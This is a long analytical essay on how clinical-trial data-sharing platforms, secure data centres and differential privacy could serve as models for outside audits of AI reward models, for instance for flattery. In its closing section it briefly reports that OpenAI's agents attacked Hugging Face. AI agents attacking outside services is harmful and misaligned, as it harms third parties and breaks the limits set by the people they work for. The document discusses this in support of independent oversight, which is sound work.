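Three large platforms handle requests for trial data. The YODA Project, which Joseph Ross co-directs at Yale University, mainly offers data from Johnson & Johnson trials. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR) started in 2013 and covers trials by GSK and about a dozen other sponsors. Vivli, a nonprofit, lists trials from 59 contributors, and GSK has sent all new requests there since 2023 (GSK, 2025).

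Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* sets out the procedure for a researcher who wants Johnson & Johnson's data:

1. The researcher submits a proposal that names the trials, the question, the planned statistics and any conflicts of interest. The researcher's institution must be able to sign a contract.
2. YODA checks that the purpose is scientific and that the data could answer the question. If its staff can't judge this, they bring in experts with no ties to Yale's project or the company.
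3. Everyone involved takes training, and the institution signs a data use agreement that lasts one year and can be renewed.
4. The researcher analyses the data on a secure platform that provides statistical software but doesn't allow copying or downloading.
5. The researcher reports the results. YODA publishes the proposal, any outside reviews and its decision.

The other two platforms work in much the same way, although Vivli lets researchers download some data with permission. YODA also posts its standard agreements (Future of Privacy Forum, 2023), so applicants can read the terms before they start.

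The duty to report results came from experience with early researchers, many of whom treated the data as an "extra" project and never finished, as Ross recalls in Clinical Leader's *A Decade Of Data Sharing* (2025). YODA responded by making its expectations clearer and checking every year whether each team was still working. Researchers can return to the data for five years after a project ends to verify their findings and answer questions, but any new analysis needs a new approval.

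### Who can refuse

At YODA, Yale's staff and an independent steering committee decide which data requests to approve. They refuse requests that serve litigation or commercial interests, and requests for material outside the scheme, such as genetic data. Johnson & Johnson checks whether anyone is already doing similar research, but an overlap doesn't block the proposal. The company has more power over trials that aren't on the platform yet, because it assesses whether it can lawfully share their data and how much work that would take.

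CSDR's sponsors check each proposal before an independent panel sees it. They have turned some down because the patients' consent didn't cover the research, or because the trial never collected the data requested, according to CSDR's list of proposals that *Did Not Meet Requirements*. They can also refuse a proposal over a conflict of interest or a competitive risk. An AI company would probably rely on competitive risk most, but CSDR's *Metrics* page attributes only two refusals out of 757 proposals to this category.

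Vivli applies each contributor's own rules. Pfizer has refused several requests as outside its sharing policy, including one about predicting how children and adolescents respond to antidepressants, according to Vivli's public list of denials. Bayer, by contrast, promises to take no part in the decision and leave it to an independent panel. The promise appears in the data statement of a paper on one of its cancer drugs, *Functional assessment in patients with castration-resistant prostate cancer treated with darolutamide*.

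Most refusals at CSDR happen before anyone writes a proposal. Researchers can ask about trials that a company hasn't listed, and by September 2022 they had asked about 1,791. The companies said no to 1,034 of these, or 58%. GSK refused 28% and Eisai 91%. Some of these refusals probably had good grounds, such as old consent forms that ruled out sharing. But a platform's approval rate is a poor measure of openness when the companies choose what to list. An AI company could approve every request to study the reward models it lists and leave out any it doesn't want examined.

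### How much researchers use the platforms

The latest figures come from different dates.

| | YODA | CSDR | Vivli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials listed | Over 500 (January 2026) | 3,072 (April 2024) | 8,711 (October 2026) |
| Requests | 385 (April 2024) | 757 (spring 2024) | 2,233 (October 2026) |
| Approved | 368 | 484 | 1,054 |
| Refused | 2 | 117, including some that the panel told researchers to resubmit | 281 |
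| Publications | 215 (January 2026) | 129 (spring 2024) | 646 (October 2026) |

YODA had approved 431 proposals by January 2025. Vivli's figures don't add up to its total because its categories overlap. Researchers withdrew 865 requests from Vivli, about three times as many as were denied. Some of them may have lost interest or funding, but a slow or discouraging process could also explain the withdrawals.

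Demand was low at first. Applied Clinical Trials described an early study of three schemes, including CSDR and YODA, that together offered 3,255 trials but had received only 234 proposals. An AI company that opens its reward models and gets few requests in the first year should probably not conclude that nobody wants access.

YODA aims to decide on a proposal within 30 days and to provide the data within 30 days of receiving the signed agreement. CSDR has published waiting times for proposals submitted in 2021. Only four had led to data access, after an average of 5.5 months. Across all that year's proposals, the sponsors' checks took an average of two months, the contract 1.4 months and the independent panel's review one month.

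CSDR's and Vivli's totals don't separate requests to test an original result from requests to study a new question, so they can't show how often the platforms serve as a check on companies. Ross reports that replications through YODA have supported the original studies, but doesn't give a number.

Ross also reports no breaches of patients' privacy, no commercial or legal use of the data, and no false safety scares that disrupted patients' care. This is an insider's account of one platform, which Johnson & Johnson funds through a grant to Yale, but it is useful evidence because GSK and others had warned that outsiders' bad analyses could frighten patients away from good drugs.

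### Medtronic and the two teams

YODA began with doubts about a Medtronic product, rhBMP-2, a protein used in spinal surgery to make bone grow. In 2011, articles in *The Spine Journal* argued that the trials Medtronic had sponsored greatly under-reported complications. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Sharing Health Data* (2022), Medtronic approached YODA's future directors for an independent study that would replicate its results.

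Yale gave the company's patient-level data to two teams, at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University. They worked separately and published their findings in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2013. The York team found that the protein made vertebrae somewhat more likely to fuse than a graft of the patient's own bone did, but the improvement in pain was too small to matter to patients. The Oregon team found no proven clinical advantage and concluded that the early journal articles had misrepresented the protein's benefits and harms. Both teams saw more cancers among patients who received the protein, though the numbers were small.

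Hiring two teams costs more, but it makes the result much harder to dismiss. Medtronic couldn't easily blame one team's methods or prejudices for findings that York and Oregon shared. When the teams differed, as they did on fusion, readers could see that the answer depended partly on how the analysts had handled the data. Two auditors of a reward model could similarly disagree about which answers count as flattery and which as tact, and readers could use that disagreement to judge how firm the result was.

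The Medtronic case is weaker evidence that companies will volunteer access, because Medtronic asked for a review when surgeons were already attacking its product in print. A company facing no accusations has less to gain from a review.

### Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, gave 275 depressed adolescents either paroxetine (sold as Paxil and Seroxat), an older drug called imipramine, or a placebo. The resulting paper, published in a psychiatric journal in 2001, called paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective". In 2002, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration judged that the trial had failed. American doctors wrote over two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents that year, according to the New York State Attorney General's office, as cited in *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015).

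A 2004 settlement with New York State obliged GSK to publish its internal report on the trial. In 2013, a team led by the psychiatrist Jon Jureidini asked for the underlying data as well. Doshi describes the negotiations in *Putting GlaxoSmithKline to the test over paroxetine*. GSK insisted on an analysis plan, so the team copied most of one from the company's own protocol. GSK's independent panel then had to review that plan.

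The case report forms, the doctors' original records of each patient, were harder to get. GSK refused at first, saying it gave them only to regulators and that they contained names. The team answered that the forms' only additional identifiers were initials, which someone could black out in minutes. GSK eventually provided the forms, about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote desktop.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015), the team's reanalysis in the *BMJ*, found that neither drug worked better than the placebo on any outcome that the protocol had specified. On a standard depression scale, scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo. The protocol had set four points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. The original paper's favourable results came from four measures that weren't in the protocol.

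The harms changed even more. The table shows how many patients had suicidal or self-injuring behaviour in each account of the same trial.

| | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's internal report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The reanalysis included the weeks when patients were coming off the drugs, and it classed two cases, one on imipramine and one on placebo, as only possible. But labels also mattered a great deal, because the company's coding system put most of the suicidal events under "emotional lability", where few readers would look for them.

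The team needed only GSK's internal report to recheck whether the drugs worked, and the report's efficacy numbers were accurate. To recheck the harms, the team needed the original forms, which included 23 adverse events on paroxetine that the company's listings had missed. A company's summary of its preference data could hide flattery just as easily under a heading such as "supportive tone", and an auditor who received only the totals would have no way to notice it.

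### What the interface cost

The researchers, who called GSK's remote desktop "the periscope", could see only one page of a form at a time and couldn't print pages, write notes in the margins or sort the records. Jureidini and Nardo (2014), in *Inadequacy of remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis of data*, also complained that the system repeatedly required several passwords and didn't allow outside software. GSK's chief medical officer, Shannon (2014), in *GlaxoSmithKline on its remote desktop interface for independent reanalysis*, said he was sorry that the researchers had had difficulty.

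Examining 93 of the 275 forms took about 1,000 hours, or almost 11 hours each. At that rate, all 275 would have taken nearly 3,000 hours. One person working full time on a six-week audit would have examined about 22 forms.

The restrictions also weakened the analysis. Le Noury and colleagues had wanted several people to classify the events independently to reduce bias, but the interface made that impractical. One researcher read all 93 forms that the team reviewed, and a second helped with the ambiguous cases. The team sensibly concentrated on patients who had left the trial or become suicidal, but we don't know what the other 182 forms would have added. At least 1,000 pages were also missing from the 93 forms.

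A language model could now sort 77,000 pages quickly if GSK allowed one inside the interface. An AI company's secure machine could have the same defect as GSK's if it let an auditor view preference comparisons only one at a time. Searching 100,000 comparisons for ones in which the user was mistaken would then take months. An auditor should therefore try a small version of the task on the machine before agreeing to a deadline.

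The researchers declared conflicts of interest. David Healy, one of the team, had been an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jureidini to analyse documents for a class action over the same trial. A strict vetting rule might have excluded the people who cared enough to spend 1,000 hours examining the data through a remote desktop. They published their detailed tables and code so that others could check for bias, which seems better than excluding critics who are also experts.

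Access to the trial data did not correct the published record. The original paper had been cited 451 times by the time the journal finally attached an expression of concern, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The critic had sued to have the paper retracted, but a judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026, ruling that the critic had no standing. The journal's own review was still open then, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

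### Europe's rules on commercial secrets

In Europe, publication depends less on the company's goodwill. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the European Union, adopted a policy in 2014 of publishing the clinical reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a drug. Companies can propose to black out commercially confidential passages, but the agency decides. The policy has so far covered reports, not records of individual patients.

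By 2013, AbbVie and InterMune had gone to court to block the release of trial data, as Doshi noted at the time. In January 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in two later cases, brought by PTC Therapeutics and by the animal health companies MSD and Intervet. The companies wanted to stop the European Medicines Agency from giving study reports to people who had requested them under the EU's law on access to documents. The court held that the agency didn't have to presume that whole reports were confidential. A company that objects must identify particular passages and explain how releasing them would harm it, and a merely hypothetical risk isn't enough.

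The agency's routine publication proved less durable than the legal principle. The agency suspended most routine publication in 2018, as Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It still published reports on COVID-19 products during the suspension, and restarted the rest in stages from 2023.

The court's test could apply to an audit report on a reward model. OpenAI, for example, would have to explain how a rival would benefit from learning a particular rubric weight, and couldn't withhold every score simply by saying that graders are secret. But the rulings concern documents that a public body already holds, so they wouldn't give anyone a right to access a reward model on a company's own servers unless a regulator first obtained the relevant documents.

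### How far the analogy holds

Trial data are fixed, so researchers cannot question the patients in Study 329 again as they were in 1997, or recreate the missing pages. A reward model will score any new answer, so an auditor who gets an ambiguous result can write better prompts and try again. Approving one analysis plan in advance, as YODA does, would lose much of that advantage, so a panel could more sensibly approve a subject and a number of queries.

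Unlimited questions also make false alarms more likely. An auditor who checks a reward model for 100 biases it doesn't have, at the usual 5% significance threshold, should expect about five to look real. Ross recommends that researchers state their plans in advance, partly so that reviewers can check whether the researchers followed them. This practice would be worth keeping for an auditor's final test, but not for the exploration before it.

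Trial data also differ from reward models in that they describe patients. The platforms' safeguards therefore mainly protect privacy, and their panels mostly judge scientific merit. Those panels have little practice in judging what a competitor could do with a result. An AI panel would need members who can judge this, preferably ones who don't currently work for a rival. Preference data are the closest match to patients' records, and the rules on consent, removing names and destroying copies would carry over to them with few changes.

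A reward model is also a production tool, and a rival that obtained one could start using it to train models the same day. A rival that obtained paroxetine's trial data would still face patents and regulators before it could sell anything. YODA's clean record may therefore be partly due to how little anyone could gain by cheating, and it would be risky to assume that vetted researchers would behave as well with a much more tempting secret.

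Auditors of reward models would need faster access than trial data sharing usually provides. The reanalysis of Study 329 appeared 14 years after the original paper and still mattered because doctors were still citing the trial, but a company may replace a reward model within months. The average wait at CSDR is 5.5 months, longer than Apollo's entire four-month assessment at OpenAI. A panel for reward models would therefore have to approve researchers and standard contracts before anyone knew which model the researchers would examine. YODA's five-year right to verify findings would transfer well, however, because the company could keep a frozen copy of each audited model. The copy would cost little to store and would become less useful to a thief every year.

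The independent panel is worth copying, provided that it also helps decide which graders the company lists. The duty to report results is worth copying too, because an unpublished audit doesn't protect anyone outside the company. YODA's practice of posting its decisions may be the easiest feature to adopt. If an AI company had to post its decisions and the reasons for them, outsiders could see, for example, that it had allowed the flattery test on its general preference model but refused it on the grader trained on users' thumbs-up ratings.

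## What secure data centres and disclosure control can and cannot protect

GSK's remote desktop was a clumsy version of a secure data centre, a locked-down computing environment where approved researchers analyse data they cannot take away. Statistical agencies have run such centres for more than twenty years and have developed detailed rules about which results researchers can take out. Their experience applies to reward models only by analogy, because no AI company appears to have put a reward model in a secure data centre for outsiders to study.

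### The Five Safes

British centres usually organise their precautions under the Five Safes, a set of headings that began at the Office for National Statistics (ONS) in 2003. The last column of the table is an analogy.

| | What ONS requires | Equivalent for a reward model audit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Ethical, valuable research that benefits the public | An agreed subject, such as flattery |
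| Safe people | Trained and accredited researchers | Vetted researchers with no current ties to a rival |
| Safe settings | Secure technology and approved locations | A supervised machine or a hardware enclave |
| Safe data | Records with identifying details removed | Preference data without names or private messages |
| Safe outputs | A check that results can't identify anyone | A check for personal data and for agreed company secrets |

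A centre that is strict about one safeguard can sometimes relax another. According to its *Service updates*, ONS gives each dataset an access level. Researchers can use Level 0 data only in a supervised room, but can use Level 3 data from home over an approved connection. Similarly, an AI company could let researchers query a retired reward model from their own offices but keep the company's current rubrics in a locked room.

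### How the centres work

ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) reports over 6,000 accredited researchers, about 1,900 of them active at any time. The service had 868 current projects in July 2026. Anyone can look up the accredited researchers and their projects in the UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers*.

The process is slow. In the year to September 2026, ONS took a median of 50 working days to approve a project, including time spent waiting for researchers to answer questions, and another 17 to provide the data, or about 13 weeks in all.

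ONS also bans researchers from importing or exporting machine learning model files. The ban on exports protects the people in the data, because a trained model can memorise records. The ban on imports would seriously hamper a reward model audit, because an auditor could not bring in a language model to search the preference data.

The United States had 37 Federal Statistical Research Data Centers in February 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*. Federal agencies run them in partnership with research institutions. An older notice, the bureau's *Newly Available Information on FSRDC Projects Using Census Bureau Data*, counts more than 600 projects under way or completed. Researchers who use the bureau's confidential records swear to protect them for life and can face up to five years in prison for breaking the oath, while a company can't impose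 a comparable penalty through a confidentiality agreement.

American researchers apply for confidential data from 16 statistical agencies through a common system, which covers more than the research data centres. NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 317 applications in 2025. Reviews took an average of 53 days when one agency owned the data and 129 days when several did. Four agencies paused reviews, postponed their application windows or withdrew datasets during the year. A researcher with a good proposal could therefore still be delayed or denied data, and access that depends on one company's goodwill would be at least as easily interrupted.

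OpenSAFELY, which the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute developed for NHS patient records, is the closest working example of sending the auditor's code to the data. The institute's *OpenSAFELY in brief* (2025) describes how researchers write their analysis using dummy data and submit the code, which the platform runs on real records that the researchers never access directly. They view summary tables and graphs in a tool called Airlock, and staff check the results before release. NHS England approves every user and project. In February 2026 the platform opened to research on topics other than COVID-19, and the first application window lasted about two months, according to the institute's *OpenSAFELY news you can apply to do non covid research from today* (2026).

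OpenSAFELY also keeps a public log of all activity on real patient data, with links to the code. According to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024), the system records who requested each job and when it ran. A similar log for a reward model would let outsiders check that an auditor had asked only about the agreed subject and that the company had run every test it promised. It would also make the test questions public, and the company could then train on them. The auditor could avoid this by first logging only a fingerprint of the code, then releasing the code after retiring the test.

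It is hard to say how often these three systems have failed. ONS has a policy on investigating breaches, but its quarterly figures cover only projects and waiting times. The best-documented failure happened at a different institution, UK Biobank.

### The UK Biobank breach

UK Biobank holds health data on 500,000 volunteers. On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned it by email that someone was offering its data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) published its oversight committee's findings in June. Three listings appeared to offer participants' records, without names or addresses. In two of the three cases, someone who wasn't registered on the research project had used a registered researcher's account. The committee believes that nobody bought the data, but it relied heavily on what the hospitals involved told it and could verify little of it.

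Since 2024, most researchers had been able to use the data only on UK Biobank's own platform, which blocked downloads of the original files. But they could still download their results, and nobody checked what the results contained. The sellers apparently modified the records and downloaded them as results. UK Biobank had adopted the Five Safes, but under "safe outputs" it listed its review of researchers' publications, which can't stop a file from leaving the platform.

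*How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* (Jefferson and Smith, 2026) concludes that UK Biobank had relied more on contracts than on technical controls. The UK has about 100 secure environments for health data, and no mandatory standard covers them all. *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* (Inoue, 2026) argues that institutions can't depend on vetting people before access and must keep supervising them afterwards. The UK Biobank breach supports this, since vetting the registered researchers didn't stop colleagues from borrowing their accounts.

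A reward model audit could fail in the same way. Someone using an auditor's account could save 25,000 individual scores, enough to start training a copy, in a file labelled "results". A person checking the file would notice immediately, because a report on the flattery test needs only a few averages. UK Biobank, which has tens of thousands of users, estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, but an AI company hosting six auditors could easily read everything they wanted to take out.

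Data is much harder to control once researchers have downloaded copies. About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted UK Biobank data they downloaded under earlier rules. An AI company that let auditors download its preference data might have the same problem.

UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April, which interrupted the work of thousands of researchers who had done nothing wrong. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the platform would reopen in stages, with stricter checks on researchers and their institutions. UK Biobank had a strong reason to reopen because it exists to share data, but an AI company might not restore access after a comparable breach.

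### Europe's rules on platform data

UK Biobank chose to share its data, but the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, can require companies to share theirs. Vetted researchers can request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks to society. According to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025), the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, and the data can include information about how recommendation algorithms work. A recommendation algorithm scores posts much as a reward model scores answers, so this is probably the closest the law comes to the access an auditor would want. But the act gives nobody a general right to examine an AI company's reward models.

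A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the company has its EU base, makes the final decision on access. The coordinator checks that applicants belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. Researchers must also promise to make their results publicly available free of charge. The coordinator then chooses the form of access, taking into account personal data, trade secrets and the security of the service (Van Bael & Bellis, *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA*, 2025).

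A company that receives a request has 15 days to ask the coordinator to amend it. The company can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if providing the data would seriously endanger the service's security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the researcher's need. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide. The detailed rules also provide for mediation, according to Hogan Lovells.

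Trade secrets can therefore change how researchers get access, for example by requiring them to work in a secure environment. The act's preamble states that commercial interests should not be a reason to refuse data that the research needs. If a similar rule covered reward models, a company that objected to showing an auditor its rubric would have to offer a substitute, such as scores for the auditor's own answers.

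Nobody appears to have published figures on the outcomes of the first year's requests, so it is unclear how strictly coordinators apply these rules. Preparations included a pilot with several coordinators and a common framework with deadlines for each step, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, also surveyed 116 researchers about their needs and the barriers they faced, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*.

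### Rules for what can leave

Statistical disclosure control (methods for publishing results from confidential data without revealing individual records) determines what researchers can take out of a secure environment. The simplest rule is a minimum count, and agencies commonly block any figure based on fewer than about ten people. If an auditor breaks the preference data down by language and only three labellers judged answers in Welsh, the Welsh row reveals a lot about each of them. A checker who blocks that row may have to block a second one, because otherwise anyone with the total could work out the Welsh figure by subtracting the other rows.

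Statistics about a large group can also reveal individual choices. If all 40 labellers in a table row chose the flattering answer, readers know how each of them chose.

Dominance rules block the publication of totals that come mostly from one contributor. Suppose three companies in a district have sales of £80 million, £15 million and £5 million, and an agency publishes the total of £100 million. The second company can subtract its own sales and learn that the largest sold at most £85 million, about 6% above the true figure. One common rule blocks a total if the largest contributor supplies more than a set share, such as 75%. Another blocks it if everyone apart from the top two adds up to less than, say, 10% of the largest. This total fails both tests, because the largest company supplies 80% of it and the third company's £5 million is less than 10% of £80 million.

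The same thing can happen in preference data. If one labeller made 450 of the 500 comparisons about medicine, the average for medicine mostly reflects that person's judgements, even though 500 is a large count.

Output checkers apply rules like these to every table, graph and regression. They also have to use judgement, because a result that looks harmless may reveal private information when combined with an earlier one. For example, an auditor might report that the flattering answer won 305 of 500 comparisons, then correct this to 302 of 497 after a labeller withdraws consent. Both figures pass the minimum count, but the difference between them shows that the labeller made three comparisons and chose the flattering answer every time.

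Most British centres for health data do this checking largely by hand, according to Jefferson and Smith. A person checking by eye could not compare each new result with thousands of old ones. Checking can also delay the release of results, and ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* describes how ONS replaced its earlier system with a single level of clearance.

### Too many accurate answers

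In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that a database that answers too many questions too accurately reveals almost all its records, even if every answer is about a group. For example, an auditor might learn that exactly one of Ana and Ben chose flattery, and that both Ben and Chloe did. Neither answer is about a single person, but from the two together the auditor can deduce that Ben and Chloe chose flattery and Ana didn't.

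In the general case, a database records whether each of n people chose flattery. An attacker can ask how many people in any group did so, and every answer is within E of the truth. The attacker then searches for any list of choices that fits all the answers to within E. That list will be wrong about at most 4E people.

The proof starts with the people whom the attacker's list wrongly marks as choosing flattery. For this group, the list's count of flattery choices is the size of the group, and the true count is zero. Both counts are within E of the same answer, so they differ by at most 2E, and the group has at most 2E members. The same argument applies to the people wrongly marked as choosing correction, so the list has at most 4E errors. With 10,000 people and answers accurate to within 100, the attacker would get at least 96% of the choices right.

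Asking about every possible group drawn from 10,000 people would take 2^10,000 questions, which is infeasible. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that far fewer are enough if the errors are well below the square root of the number of people, which is 100 here. The number of questions then grows only a little faster than the number of people, and a computer can efficiently find a list that matches the answers. A database owner who wants to prevent this has to limit the questions or make the answers substantially less accurate.

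Researchers at the US Census Bureau used published tables from the 2010 census to reconstruct individual records, each giving a person's census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. They then matched these records to a file that contained names. They initially estimated that an attacker with a good enough file could reidentify 179 million people, about 58% of the population.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objects that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, and that different reconstructions attach different identities to the same records. The bureau's fuller account, *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), partly answers this objection. It reports that in 70% of census blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could confirm from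 the published tables alone that the reconstruction was exact.

*Escalation of Commitment* (2024) disputes what reconstructing the records achieves. The bureau had already altered some records before making the tables, so even an exact reconstruction recovers only the altered data. This is a reasonable objection to the reidentification figures, but it doesn't show that detailed tables are safe to publish. The paper accepts that, for a significant majority of blocks, a handful of the 235 block-level tables are enough to reconstruct the records used to make them.

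For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau switched to a method based on differential privacy. When its researchers applied it to the 2010 data, reidentification rates fell greatly and the statistics still met the bureau's quality requirements. The method remains controversial, and in 2026 the bureau came under new restrictions on its privacy-protection methods, according to the Data Rescue Project's *New Report Documents Continued Staffing, Leadership Strains at Federal Statistical Agencies*.

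An auditor who publishes ten percentages from a large preference dataset is unlikely to expose anyone this way. An interactive tool would be dangerous if it let researchers count flattering choices thousands of times, each time in any group of labellers they chose.

### Differential privacy and a worked example

The limit that differential privacy places on any one record's influence has an exact definition. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ in a single person's record. A method of producing results is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

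P(result in S, using D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, using D′)

The smaller ε is, the less the result can reveal about anyone. At ε = 0, every result would be equally likely whatever any person had chosen, so the result would be useless. At ε = 1, changing one person's record can make any result at most 2.72 times as likely. Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's choice and thinks there is a 50% chance that the last labeller chose flattery. After seeing the published result, the attacker can be at most 73% sure of that labeller's choice.

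The usual way to achieve this for a single number is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell shape. The scale of the noise is the largest change that one person's record could make to the number, divided by ε.

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 preference pairs, each from a different person, and the flattering answer won 5,432 of them, or 54.32%. If one person had chosen differently, the share would change by 1/10,000. With ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points, so the auditor might publish 54.33%. The noise would exceed 0.1 percentage points only about once in 22,000 tries.

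The noise barely affects the finding. The ordinary sampling error, which comes from having asked these 10,000 people and not others, is about half a percentage point, roughly 35 times the typical size of the noise.

The example assumes that each pair comes from a different person, which fits product users better than paid labellers. If 40 labellers had judged 250 pairs each, one person could change the share by 250/10,000. The noise would then need a scale of 2.5 percentage points, and the auditor could no longer be sure that flattery had won more than half the time. The auditor could protect single comparisons instead of whole people, but that would give the labellers much weaker protection.

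Each further question also uses up some of the protection, because the values of ε add up. An auditor who wanted to ask 100 questions about the same 10,000 people, with a total ε of 1, would have only 0.01 for each, which would raise the scale of the noise to one percentage point per answer. With 1,000 questions it would be ten points, enough to hide most findings about flattery. This increase in noise is how differential privacy prevents the attack that Dinur and Nissim described.

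Breaking the results into separate groups uses less of the privacy budget. If the auditor divides the 10,000 people into 100 groups of 100, each person affects only one group's figure, so every group can have the full ε of 1. The noise still has a scale of one percentage point, because each person makes up a hundredth of their group.

No formula determines ε, so someone has to choose it. The Census Bureau set it at 19.61 for the 2020 data that states use to draw electoral districts, because users needed accurate counts for small areas. At that level, the definition of differential privacy alone guarantees very little. An auditor releasing one or two headline figures could choose a much smaller ε, which gives stronger protection.

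### When the secret is the average

All these methods hide individual records so that people can safely publish the average. An AI company may want to hide the average itself.

Differential privacy preserves aggregate figures such as the 54% in the example. A company might consider that figure damaging because it shows that the preference data leans towards flattery, or valuable because a rival could use it to learn what kind of data the company collects. Adding enough noise to hide the figure would defeat the purpose of the audit.

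The methods are even less suited to rubrics. Suppose staff decide that accuracy should count for 0.4 of the score and warmth for 0.6. No labeller's record affects those weights, so differential privacy would add no noise, and an auditor could publish both exactly without breaking its guarantee. A minimum count wouldn't protect the weights either, since they don't describe any group of people.

The reward model has the same problem on a larger scale, because it is a kind of average of the preference data. A company could train it with differential privacy, which would make it harder to find out how a particular user voted. But a rival who copied the model would still get the general preferences it wants.

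Agencies protect companies' secrets in business statistics by treating each company as a single record among many. An auditor could similarly publish one average across several AI developers, but there are too few leading AI companies to hide any one company's result among the others. If five developers took part, each could change the average flattery rate by up to 20 percentage points, so at ε = 1 the noise would have a scale of 20 percentage points. Five is also below the usual minimum count, and a developer could subtract its own result to learn more about the other four.

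Some leaks do respond well to these methods, as the table shows.

| Possible leak | Precautions that help | What they leave exposed |
|---|---|---|
| How a particular labeller or user chose | Removing names, minimum counts, differential privacy | The record itself, to an auditor who reads it in the secure environment |
| A user's private messages | Removing messages, output checking | Details an auditor remembers |
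| The reward model's weights | A secure setting, output checking | Very little |
| Thousands of scores that could train a copy | Output checking, releasing only averages | General facts about what the model prefers |
| A rubric's wording or weights | Keeping them out of the auditor's sight; otherwise vetting and confidentiality agreements | Anything short enough to remember |
| The audit's main finding | None | The finding |

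The secure environment is therefore most useful for protecting bulky material. It would also help protect the people in the preference data, who have the least say in whether an audit takes place. Output checkers could protect some company secrets too, but they would need a list of them. A statistician can tell that a count of three is risky without knowing anything about the labellers, but can't tell that 0.4 is a valuable rubric weight unless the company has said so. The company should write the list before the audit starts, so that it can't later add an embarrassing result as a secret.

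### Taking a trained model out

Researchers increasingly want to take trained models, not just tables, out of secure environments. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that existing guidelines for checking outputs didn't satisfactorily cover trained models. Unlike a table of ten numbers, a model can have millions of parameters, so a checker can't read through them to see whether they include a patient's record.

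Some models contain records in plain form. A nearest-neighbour model, which classifies a new case by finding the most similar old ones, has to store the old cases. A decision tree can have a branch that applies to only one person, which breaks the minimum count just as a table row with only one person would. Large neural networks are harder to assess. Checkers are normally wary of a regression with nearly as many coefficients as records, because it may reproduce the data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters and a million training comparisons has 70,000 parameters for each comparison.

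GRAIMATTER, a British project that reported in 2022, drew up recommendations for releasing trained models from secure environments. A later project, SACRO, developed software to help staff check outputs. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes its machine learning tools, SACRO-ML, which support checks at two points. Before training, researchers can check whether the type of model and its settings are likely to cause a problem, so that they don't train a large model that staff would then refuse to release. After training, staff can run several simulated attacks on the model to measure how much it reveals.

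One such attack is membership inference, which Feng and colleagues applied to preference data. Staff could take 1,000 records used in training and 1,000 similar ones held back from it, then measure how often an attacker correctly identifies which group a record came from. Random guessing would be right half the time. If the attacker is right 52% of the time, the model probably reveals little about most people, though a few unusual records could still be at risk. Staff should keep the model inside the secure data centre if the figure is 80%.

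This is the closest existing guidance for a reward model audit. Auditors may train small models of their own, such as the classifier for users' politics described earlier, and might want to publish them so that others could check the results. SACRO-ML's approach would give the company a better basis for allowing or refusing publication than a blanket ban like the one at ONS.

The company could also run the same attacks on its own reward model before opening a research interface. Nobody outside the companies knows how much a proprietary reward model would reveal about its training comparisons, but the company has both the training records and the held-back ones, so it could measure this and decide whether to round the scores. On the wider risk of models revealing training data, UK Biobank's oversight committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt an AI model trained on participants'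 records to reproduce them, and wants a faster review of the problem.

None of these tests measures capability leakage. An auditor could train a substitute reward model on 100,000 of the company's scores for invented conversations. This model would pass every simulated attack because its training data included no real person's record, but it might still be good enough for a rival to use.

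## Who sets the scope and who may publish

Disclosure rules can protect labellers' records, but someone still has to decide what an auditor may examine and whether the findings become public. So far, AI companies have made most of these decisions themselves. The outside assessments that began in 2026 are the closest real test of how well this works, but they offer only an analogy because none of them is an audit of a reward model.

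### From pledge to pilot

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a joint standards body. Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The public was worried because NPR and others had reported how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

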